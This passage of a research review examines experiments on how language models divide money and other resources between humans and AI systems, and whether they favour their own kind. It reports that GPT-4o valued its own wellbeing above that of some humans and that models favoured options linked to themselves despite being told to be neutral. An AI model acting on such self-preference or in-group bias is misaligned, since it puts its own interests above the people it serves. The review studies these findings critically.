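A third reply is that some resources are more useful to an AI than dollars are. Computing time lets a program do more work, and so do tokens, which Johnson and Obradovich had their models divide. But a resource can help an AI do its work without benefiting the AI. An AI agent halfway through a job needs computing time to finish it, and the benefit may go entirely to whoever wanted the job done. In that case the third reply amounts to the first, because the gift is really to a user.

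### Where $40 can go

If a model with $100 gives $40 to "another AI", the money could go to the company that runs that AI or to a user who sent the AI to bargain for them. If nobody can collect the money, the model has wasted it.

In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a giver whose dislike of being ahead (β) is 0.6 gives $50 to an AI that will pass the money to an ordinary user, and nothing to an AI whose share nobody collects. The gift is harder to predict if a company gets the money, because a giver may not mind being $100 ahead of a large firm, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo was less generous to a millionaire in Henry's experiment. A giver with the same values could therefore give "another AI" $0, $50 or something in between, depending on what it assumes will happen to the money.

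The $60 the model keeps may disappear too. In that case, a model that splits the money based only on usefulness would give a person all $100.

An experiment on this question has to separate the effects of what the resource is, who finally receives it, and whether the prompt gives that information. Johnson and Obradovich changed the recipient's label and what happened to the tokens at the same time. Araujo and Uhlig used dollars, as did Xie and colleagues, and neither study specified what an AI would do with the money. Their results therefore combine how the model treats AI systems with what it assumes about the recipient.

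Changing the resource creates another problem, because an hour of computing time may be worth a lot to an AI agent and very little to a retired teacher. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) has a similar problem with gambles over goods such as money and GPUs, the chips that run AI models. A choice between gambles depends on both a model's attitude to risk and how much it values an extra unit of the good, and the study doesn't separate the two. It reports that models often seem to treat the amount of a good as its value. Gambles alone can't show whether models also do this when sharing, but if they do, $40 given to an AI would count as $40 of benefit even if the AI could do nothing with it, and the no-needs argument would have little effect on their offers.

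### An experiment with people that varied the payee

In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) ran an experiment with human givers that separated what the recipient was called from who received the money. They also reviewed the instructions of 160 earlier experiments with machine players and found that 132 gave participants no information about what happened to the machine's earnings, so this omission is not limited to research on language models.

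In the paper's own experiment, 899 people made decisions for real money. Each person chose 30 times between two splits, one of which was better for the chooser. Some played a dictator game, and others played a game in which the other player moved first. The table gives the rate of unselfish choices across both games.

| Other player and payee | Unselfish choices |
| --- | --- |
| A human | 29.9% |
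| A machine, with another participant as payee | 24.3% |
| A machine, with its programmer as payee | 23.5% |
| A machine, no information about the payee | 14.5% |
| A machine that keeps its earnings | 13.4% |
| A machine, with nobody as payee | 9.4% |

Putting a machine between the giver and a human payee lowered the rate by 5.6 points. Removing the human payee as well, so that nobody got the money, lowered it by another 15 points, so the payee mattered more than twice as much as the machine label. According to the separate summary of the dictator game on the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* page, willingness to share almost doubled when another participant was the payee, compared with no information.

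Von Schenk and colleagues also estimated how much weight people put on the other player's money when they were ahead. This weight, which has the same meaning as Fehr and Schmidt's β, was 0.35 towards humans, about 0.25 towards machines with a human payee, and close to zero in the other three conditions. People, at least, seem to care little about the other player's money unless somebody receives it.

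Among players who had no information about the payee, 41.9% believed after playing that nobody received the machine's money. Only 18.2% of a separate group believed this after reading the same instructions without playing. Von Schenk and colleagues infer that players chose a belief that made selfishness easier to justify. A model asked to explain its split could do something similar, so an experimenter who wants to know what a model believes about the payee should ask in a separate conversation, before any money is involved.

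Earlier survey results suggest where a model might learn the argument that machines don't need money. In the survey, 299 people rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 0 to 100. Average agreement was 25.8 that machines need or desire money, and 82.6 that humans do. It was 64.6 that machines behave as if they desire money when someone has programmed them to. Text written by people with these views would give a model reasons for either a low or a high offer to an AI.

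In *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans* (2025), Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues were deliberately vague about who would be paid. Their 500 participants estimated numbers of dots, then awarded points to another human or to an AI, knowing that the points would become money for the recipient. The participants received none of this money. They favoured recipients whose estimates agreed with their own, and did so about equally for humans and AI systems.

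The study didn't measure whether people ignore an AI's lack of needs. Its scores measure how much more a recipient got for agreeing than for disagreeing, so a participant could give an AI fewer points overall and still favour agreement just as strongly. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that computing resources might suit an AI better than money, and describe finding a resource equally useful to people and AIs as an open challenge.

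### What the models' splits can show

The payee experiment could be run on language models almost unchanged. The prompt would keep the label "another AI model" and add a sentence such as "Its share will go to the person who uses it" or "Nobody will collect its share". If the first sentence raised the model's gift and the second lowered it, the model would be responding to whether anyone can use the money. Prompts with a human recipient would need matching sentences, including one saying that nobody will collect the person's share. A model that also stops giving in that case is treating humans and AI systems alike. Each sentence would need several wordings, because small changes in a prompt can change offers substantially.

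Without such an experiment, the existing splits support only modest conclusions. Taken at face value, Llama 3.3's very large offers to an AI conflict with the argument that an AI should get nothing, but they don't show that the model treated the AI as having a use for the money.

Low offers are just as ambiguous. GPT-5 mini's small offers to an AI are consistent with the argument that an AI has no needs, but the model justified minimal offers by backward induction, which assumes that the responder wants money. Araujo and Uhlig describe three kinds of explanation for the models' offers, and none includes the claim that money is useless to an AI.

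The models' acceptance thresholds also don't fit well with the argument that an AI has no needs. Mistral demanded almost half the money when it played for itself, and a player with no use for money has no obvious reason to demand any. But a model that has learned how people play would make the same demand, so the threshold isn't good evidence that Mistral has a use for money or believes it does.

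### Exchange rates between AI and human wellbeing

Another approach is to leave money out and ask how a model ranks benefits to humans and AI systems. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed models two outcomes, A and B, and asked which "implied state of the world" they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option counts as choosing each outcome half the time.

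They then gave every outcome a score that best reproduced the choices. An outcome x has an average value μx and a spread σx, which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two outcomes have the same average, the chance is 50%. If x is ahead by exactly the size of the denominator, it is 84%.

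To get an exchange rate, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity of each good and fitted a curve to the scores:

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

N might be the years of healthy life a recipient gains. The coefficient a measures how much the model responds to quantity, and b sets the height of the curve. The exchange rate comes from the quantities at which two curves are equally high. If the AI and human curves have the same a, and the AI curve is higher by d, then one year for an AI is worth e^(d/a) years for a human.

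Dividing by *a* can turn a mild preference into an extreme rate. In the invented example below, *d* is 0.5 and the denominator in the formula for *P* is 1.

| | a = 1 | a = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of choosing one AI year over one human year | 69% | 69% |
| Chance of choosing ten years over one for the same recipient | 99% | 72% |
| Human years that equal one AI year | 1.6 | 7.4 |

The two models favour the AI equally often when the quantities are equal. The second model's exchange rate is much larger because its choices depend little on quantity. An exchange rate is therefore hard to interpret without the slope of the curve relating choices to quantity.

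Mazeika and colleagues report that the 2024 model GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans. They measured wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, a health economics unit equal to one year in full health. The comparison included specific people, so a model might rank an AI above a person it has learned to rate poorly without ranking AI systems above people in general.

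These results don't settle whether models treat an AI as having something to gain. A question about improving an AI's wellbeing assumes that the AI has some, and doesn't offer the model the option of saying there is nothing to improve. A year in full health also has no clear meaning for a program. GPT-4o could answer as if the AI had wellbeing and still give an AI nothing in a dictator game.

The question has other problems. The model is asked which state of the world it would prefer, without being told that one recipient goes without so that the other can benefit. It also can't answer that it is indifferent, so a small but consistent tilt between two outcomes it regards as equal can look like a preference. And example outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot" address the model as "you", which in most writing means a person. If the questions about GPT-4o's own wellbeing used the same word,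 its apparent selfishness may partly be the preference that people ordinarily have for themselves.

Later work suggests that the method does find consistent rankings. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted scores correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. But consistent answers to a questionnaire may not carry over to other behaviour, and the paper's overall finding, according to its subtitle, is a "utility-behavior gap". In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, Arctotherium used a similar method to compare lives by race and sex, which doesn't test the result about AI wellbeing.

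*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) examines how such preferences change across five deployment contexts. It uses 50 outcomes, including sums of money, human lives, AI agency and the model's own preservation. This list is short enough for the researchers to compare all 1,225 pairs, whereas the original list of 510 outcomes has about 130,000. They also include an outcome in which nothing changes and fix its value at zero.

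That zero point would allow a direct test of the no-needs argument. A model that treats money as useless to an AI should score "an AI receives $1,000" about the same as no change, and "a person receives $1,000" much higher. Both outcomes would have to specify the payee, for the same reasons as in a dictator game.

### Dividing work when only the human can enjoy it

*Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models on a related choice. The model plays a manager who assigns each project to a human employee or an AI system. The prompt gives the difference in their expected accuracy and a score from −100 to 100 for how much more or less the employee would enjoy the project than their usual work. The study tested 21 models, with 40 answers to each of 315 combinations of the two numbers, and gave the same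 task to 200 people. A second version, given to the same models and another 600 people, also listed each project's stakes as low, medium or high.

The analysis estimates the chance of choosing the human as

P(human) = σ(c + p·accuracy difference + q·enjoyment)

where σ converts the sum to a probability, c is a general leaning towards the human or the AI, and p and q are the weights on accuracy and enjoyment. Dividing p by q gives the number of enjoyment points that make up for one point of accuracy. For people it was 3.46, so an employee who was 10 points less accurate than the AI had to enjoy the project about 35 points more to have an even chance of getting it, leaving aside any general leaning.

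Most models also gave up some accuracy for the employee's enjoyment, though they varied widely. Thirteen of the 21 models differed significantly from people, and for eight of those it took more enjoyment to offset a loss of accuracy than it did for people. GPT-5 usually chose the more accurate employee but gave enjoyment a little weight.

Stakes changed the models' choices much more than people's. When stakes were low, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight relative to accuracy than people did. When stakes were high, 19 gave it less weight than people did, and five never let enjoyment outweigh accuracy. One of those five was Llama 3.3, which was generous when it played the ultimatum game for itself. People also gave enjoyment less weight when stakes were high, going from 2.96 enjoyment points per point of accuracy to 6.11.

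Current models give weight to a human worker's experience, at least when a prompt puts a number on it. Part of the reason may be that models tend to use both figures when a prompt gives them two. Adding an irrelevant figure, such as the employee's years at the company, would show how far this is true.

The study can't show whether models give any weight to an AI's experience, because the prompt has no enjoyment score for the AI. The AI also loses nothing when the employee gets the project, and choosing a less accurate worker is worse for the organisation. The general leaning c comes closest to a preference between the two kinds of worker, since it determines the choice when accuracy is equal and the employee is indifferent. But a manager could lean towards the AI just to leave the employee free for their usual work.

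With a small change, the prompt could test the no-needs argument. The experimenter could give the AI system its own score for how strongly it prefers the project to its usual work, and see whether models trade accuracy for that score at the same rate as for human enjoyment. A model that used the human's score but ignored the AI's would be discounting a preference stated in the prompt.

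## Whether models favour their own kind

A model that treats money as useless to an AI could still favour AI systems if it classes them as its own group. "Own kind" can mean three things for a language model, and favouring its own kind in one sense doesn't imply favouring it in the others.

- It may mean AI systems in general, as opposed to humans. A model with this preference has a negative human–AI gap.
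- It may mean the AI group that a prompt assigns to the model, as opposed to another AI group. A member of "Group A" that gives more to Group A than to Group B has this preference, even if every agent in both groups is the same program.
- It may mean copies of the model itself, as opposed to other AI models. The own-kind gap measures this preference.

Most available experiments test the second preference. The third has the least evidence, and none of it comes from a model dividing money.

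### Points for two other agents

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested the first two preferences with 64 agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In each trial, an agent divided points between two others and got none itself. It picked one of 13 columns in a table, and the column set how many points each recipient got.

In the equal-penalty table, column 7 gives both recipients 12 points. Each step to the left moves one point from the second recipient to the first, so column 4 gives them 15 and 9, and column 1 gives them 18 and 6. In the other two tables, the second recipient loses roughly two points (double-penalty) or roughly half a point (half-penalty) for each point the first gains. When the recipients came from different groups, the first was always from the agent's own group, so choosing a low-numbered column favoured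 that group. In other trials, both recipients came from the same group, as a baseline.

| Table | Column 1 pays | Column 7 pays | Mean column, two AI groups | Mean column, same-group baselines | Mean column, other group human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double-penalty | 12 and −21 | 0 and 0 | 4.67 | 6.78 and 6.72 | 6.73 |
| Equal-penalty | 18 and 6 | 12 and 12 | 4.17 | 6.84 and 6.88 | 6.72 |
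| Half-penalty | 19 and −14 | −2 and −2 | 2.84 | 6.78 and 6.47 | 6.95 |

When dividing points between two AI groups, the agents clearly favoured their own. Their mean choice of 4.17 in the equal-penalty table gives about 14.8 points to the agent's own group and 9.2 to the other, or 62% and 38%. When Wang and colleagues swapped the table's two rows, the choices moved to the other end, so a preference for low numbers can't explain the result.

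The double-penalty result is probably the best evidence of favouritism, because favouring one side there lowers the recipients' combined points. Column 5, near the agents' average, gives one recipient 4 points and the other −5, while column 7 would have left both at zero. The half-penalty result looks larger but is weaker evidence. There, the combined points are highest at the ends, with 5 in columns 1 and 13 compared with −4 in column 7. An agent that wanted the biggest total would choose one of the ends, and even the slightest preference for its own group would decide which. The baselines don't rule this out, since agents that picked both ends equally often would also average 7.

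GPT-4o-mini favoured one AI group over another, but this favouritism disappeared in all three tables when the other group was human. The equal-penalty mean of 6.72 gives the human about 11.7 of the 24 points and the AI 12.3. This human–AI gap of roughly −2 percentage points is not statistically different from zero.

### Is there a norm that protects humans?

To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues argue that the model has absorbed group loyalty from human writing but has also learned a norm about how to treat humans. In their account, this norm suppresses the loyalty once the model recognises that humans are involved.

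Describing the other group as human seems to have removed the agents' group loyalty, rather than outweighed it with extra regard for humans. Group loyalty moved the average by about two columns in one table and four in another, yet the description brought the average back to around 7 in both. If the agents had simply put more weight on a human's points, that weight would have balanced group loyalty only by luck.

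Something other than a norm about humans could also switch off the apparent loyalty among AI systems. The printed prompts tell each agent "You are Student [ID] in Group [GROUP]", give it a profile as a boarding-school pupil, and never call it an AI. The apparent loyalty may therefore come from a model imitating how a schoolchild treats a rival team. In explaining why it gave 19 points to its own side and −14 to the other, one agent called the recipient "my classmate in Group A".

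This framing also makes the human condition hard to interpret. A character who is a student is also human, so it has no obvious reason to see a group of humans as outsiders. Describing the other group as human may therefore have removed the contest between two matching teams. The word "human" may also make the task look like a test of fairness, which an assistant would answer with an even split regardless of any norm it has about humans.

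The protection weakened when Wang and colleagues led agents to doubt that the others were human. This suggests that the agents responded to what they believed about the others and not only to the word "human".

A group described as teachers, or as AI systems from another company, would have been a useful control. If favouritism also disappeared towards teachers, the explanation would have little to do with protecting humans from AI. If it disappeared only when the description implied real people, the norm would be much more plausible, at least for GPT-4o-mini.

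### How much a group name is worth

An arbitrary group name is enough to make many models favour their own group, but the effect shrinks when they can keep some of what they are dividing. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, placed agents in groups with names such as Blue and Gold and had them divide ten points between one member of each group. The agent couldn't keep any points in one version, as in the experiment with students, but could keep as many as it liked in the other. Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and three from Anthropic, and measured the label's effect as how many more points the agent's own group received than the other group when the prompt showed the group names.

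When it could keep nothing for itself, GPT-4o-mini favoured its own group by 2.7 points out of 10. Its equal-penalty result works out at about 2.4 points out of 10, so the two experiments agree well even though Chen's agents weren't students. Some newer models favoured their own group much more strongly, with GPT-5.4 reaching 9.2, close to giving its own group everything.

Even a weak preference for one side could produce such extreme splits, because under Fehr and Schmidt's formula all splits are equally good for a divider that gets no share. Chen's second version supports this interpretation, since letting the agent keep points cut the median effect from about 6 points to about 2 across the twelve models with a large label effect.

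However, part of that fall occurs because the agent gives away fewer points. An agent that keeps 8 of its 10 points can't favour anyone by more than 2. In a follow-up test with GPT-4.1-mini, the agent kept about four points and the label effect was about 2.6. Assuming it gave away the other six, its own group got around 4.3 and the other group 1.7, so the label effect was about 43% of the points given away, compared with about 62% when the agent could keep nothing. Measured this way, favouritism still weakened, but much less than it did in points.

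Chen also gave agents a written history of ten earlier rounds and varied how the groups had behaved in it. The table shows some of the results, in points out of 10. Positive numbers mean the agent favoured its own group, and the last two columns come from the version in which the agent can keep points.

| Model | Group name only, can't keep points | Group name only, can keep points | After seeing each group favour itself | After seeing its own group favour the other |
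| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.7 | 1.5 | 5.7 | −5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 8.2 | −8.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 | −5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

Every model gave more to the other group after seeing its own group do so. Fixed group loyalty wouldn't reverse like this. Chen concludes that the agents copy the behaviour they observed, and the table supports that for most models. Opus 5.5 is a partial exception, because it copied generosity towards outsiders but hardly copied favouritism.

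The same mechanism may have inflated the favouritism among the student agents. Their choices became more biased over repeated trials, in which each agent wrote notes on its own decisions and later read them. When Chen showed GPT-4o-mini only its own past favouritism, the model favoured its group by 4.5 points, three times the effect of the name alone.

Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, split the points evenly or almost evenly when given only a group name. An account of group favouritism based on GPT-4o-mini is therefore out of date for these models, although two of the three still favoured one group after seeing others do so.

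*Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) reports a similar dependence on visible labels in actions that involve no money. Twenty agents, in groups called Kappa and Tilon, met in random pairs for 500 turns. The active agent could compliment the other, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticise. All six models tested, which were open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, favoured their own group when the other agent's label was visible but treated the two groups alike when the prompts hid it. The most biased, Qwen3, complimented members of its own group 14.6 percentage points more often than outsiders and cooperated with them 15.8 points more often. None of the six became more critical overall, and the bias mostly took the form of staying neutral towards outsiders instead of being kind to them.

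Agents in Lee's simulation gave up nothing by complimenting others, so the compliments resemble the splits in which the model had nothing to lose. Another condition limited cooperation and alliance offers to two of every ten turns per agent, and average favouritism was lower in all six models. That fits Chen's finding that favouritism falls when the model could keep the points for itself, but Lee's program also turned any action beyond the limit into a neutral one, which would by itself reduce favouritism. The limit is also a weaker test than letting an agent keep the points, because an agent that rations its help still gives up nothing of its own.

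The group names Kappa, Tilon, Blue and Gold do not identify anyone as an AI or as a particular model. These results show that a group name can make an agent take sides, but not that agents favour other AI systems.

### When the label is a model's name

Experiments that use the names of real model families come closer to the third preference. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) mixed 9 to 25 agents from up to five open families, including Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS. The agents had to agree on a leader in one game and on whom to remove in the other. They succeeded or failed together, and the rules did not reward siding with one's own family.

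The researchers recorded which agents adopted each other's votes, grouped the agents into clusters, and scored how well the clusters matched the families. A score near 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.08 when the prompts included no family names. When the prompts included the true names, scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.53 in the leader game and from 0.55 to 0.76 in the removal game.

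Del Giudice and colleagues then gave the agents false names, so that a Gemma agent might be told it was a Qwen among other Qwens. The clusters mostly followed the false names. Their match with the real families usually scored below 0.15, and the researchers attribute the main exceptions to small groups in which a whole real family had to share one false name. Agents also formed clusters when given colours instead of family names, with scores of up to 0.95 in the removal game.

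These agents sided with whichever agents the prompt grouped them with. They either didn't recognise the models they were actually related to without help, or recognised them but didn't favour them. Siding with a label may not be loyalty, because an outsider is an easy choice for agents who have to agree on somebody to remove. If the agents were using the labels to coordinate, it worked poorly, since the labels made the groups slower and less successful overall.

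Two other studies measured attitudes towards a model's own kind without asking models to divide resources. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models went along with a majority 13.3% of the time when they had no information about its identity. The rate was 17.4% when the majority were AI systems and the contrasting group was human, and 16.4% when the majority came from the model's own family. The increase for the model's own family was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The rate was also 16.4% for membership of an arbitrary group, so the AI label added only about one point to the effect of having any group. Models may also agree with other AI systems because they trust their answers more, which would not show that they would give those systems more money.

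*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports behaviour closer to favouritism. Models chose between candidates or technologies, some of which were linked to the model they believed they were. Even when told to be neutral and unbiased, they favoured the option linked to themselves 64.9% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. This preference, too, followed whichever identity the model had at the time. But it concerns what models select or recommend, and a model that recommends its own maker's product could still split $10 evenly between a copy of itself and a rival.

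### Playing against itself

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told models either that they were playing against themselves or that they were playing "another AI agent". The game was a public goods game with 20 rounds. In each round both players receive 10 points and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally. A player who contributes C when the two contributions total T ends the round with

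(10 − C) + 0.8·T

If both contribute everything, each gets 16. If neither contributes, each keeps 10. If only one contributes everything, that player gets 8 and the other gets 18.

GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played against Qwen3 235B. Each model had instructions to prioritise the collective welfare (C), to prioritise its own payoff (S), or neither (N, for neutral). A two-letter code shows each pair's instructions, with the first letter for GPT-4o or Llama 4 and the second for Sonnet 4 or Qwen3. Under CS, for instance, GPT-4o had the collective instruction and Sonnet 4 the selfish one. Each result is a model's average contribution when it was told that it faced itself, minus its average when it was told that it faced "another AI agent". GPT-4o's −1.956 under CN means that it contributed about two points less per round when it was told that it faced itself.

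The table gives the results, rounded to one decimal place, for pairs with matching instructions. The second study reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasons, and stopped reminding the models in every round whom they were playing.

| Model | Study 1, CC | Study 1, NN | Study 1, SS | Study 2, CC | Study 2, NN | Study 2, SS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
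| Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

The models showed no consistent preference for copies in these studies. In the first study, they contributed less to a supposed copy under collective instructions and more under selfish ones. With neutral instructions, which come closest to a model's ordinary behaviour, no difference exceeded about half a point out of 10. Across the nine combinations of instructions and four models, 22 of 36 differences favoured the copy in the first study and 12 of 36 in the second.

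The large positive effects under selfish instructions may come from a mistake in the prompts. In the first study, the selfish prompt for models playing themselves includes an instruction to prioritise their own payoff in the main text, but not in the full version in the appendix. If the models received the appendix version, only those facing "another AI agent" were told to be selfish, so those facing themselves would be expected to contribute more. In the second study, where the appendix does include the instruction, the effect nearly vanishes in two models and reverses in the other two. Other changes between the studies could also explain this difference, so someone would need to check the saved prompts to find out.

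Even a reliable increase in contributions would be weaker evidence of favouritism than a gift. A player gets back 0.8 of every point contributed, so contributing 5 points leaves the player only 1 point worse off and gives the other player 4. Over 20 rounds, a player might also contribute to encourage the other side to contribute later.

The opponent's identity also matters because a selfish player may expect its copy to make the same choice. Such a player compares the 16 points it gets if both contribute everything with the 10 it gets if both contribute nothing, so it should contribute everything even if it doesn't care about the copy. Long and Teplica noticed that models occasionally remarked that both players had similar reasoning abilities, which fits this kind of calculation. The calculation doesn't apply in a dictator game, where the recipient makes no choice to predict.

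The comparison also lacks a control in which GPT-4o is told that it is playing a different named model, such as Claude. One prompt names a specific model and the other refers only to "another AI agent", so GPT-4o may have reacted to the opponent having a name, not to the name being its own. The prompts did not tell the model which model it was, so a model that failed to recognise its own name would have seen the supposed copy as just another AI. In one explanation, Sonnet 4 took its own name as a sign that "I'm playing against another AI".

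The statement about the opponent was false in the first two studies, since GPT-4o was playing Sonnet 4. In a third study, four copies of the same model played together, so the statement was true. With collective instructions, Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when told it was playing copies of itself, and Llama 4 up to 1.5 points more. Both had done the opposite in the first study. With selfish instructions, Qwen3 contributed more when told and Llama 4 contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant difference under any instructions. Seven of the twelve comparisons were significant, and the direction still depended on the model and its instructions.

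### Kin altruism and the missing recipient

In the early dictator game, text-davinci-003 gave more to other AI models than to a human. This could be compared to kin altruism in biology, which means helping relatives because they share one's genes. The theory predicts more help for closer relatives. By analogy, a model would give most to its own copies, less to other models from the same company, still less to a rival's models, and least to humans.

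The dictator results can't test that ranking, because every AI recipient was a weaker model from the same company as text-davinci-003 and none was a copy of it. The comparison never varied how closely the AI recipients were related to the giver, so calling the result kin altruism adds a biological explanation that wasn't tested.

The ranking is still incomplete, because researchers don't appear to have published a dictator game, ultimatum game or third-party division in which they tell a model that one recipient is a copy of itself and another is a different AI. The experiments with groups suggest that such a comparison would need to include false identities. For instance, researchers could tell a Qwen model that it is Gemma and offer it a Qwen recipient and a Gemma recipient. If it gave more money to the Gemma recipient, it would be favouring the name in the prompt rather than its real copies.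 The prompts would also need to specify who collects the money, because a gift to a copy may be a gift to the model's own developer.

The closest available comparison measures caution rather than giving. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* tests when models switch from gambling to a safe option with tokens held for themselves, a human or another AI. Five of nine models behaved differently depending on the beneficiary, and all five were at least as cautious for a human as for themselves or another AI. With a stake of ten tokens, Claude Opus 5 switched 1.10 tokens earlier for a human than for itself, and 0.37 tokens earlier for itself than for another AI. Llama 4 Maverick and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 were also most cautious for a human, but took more risks with their own tokens than with another AI's.
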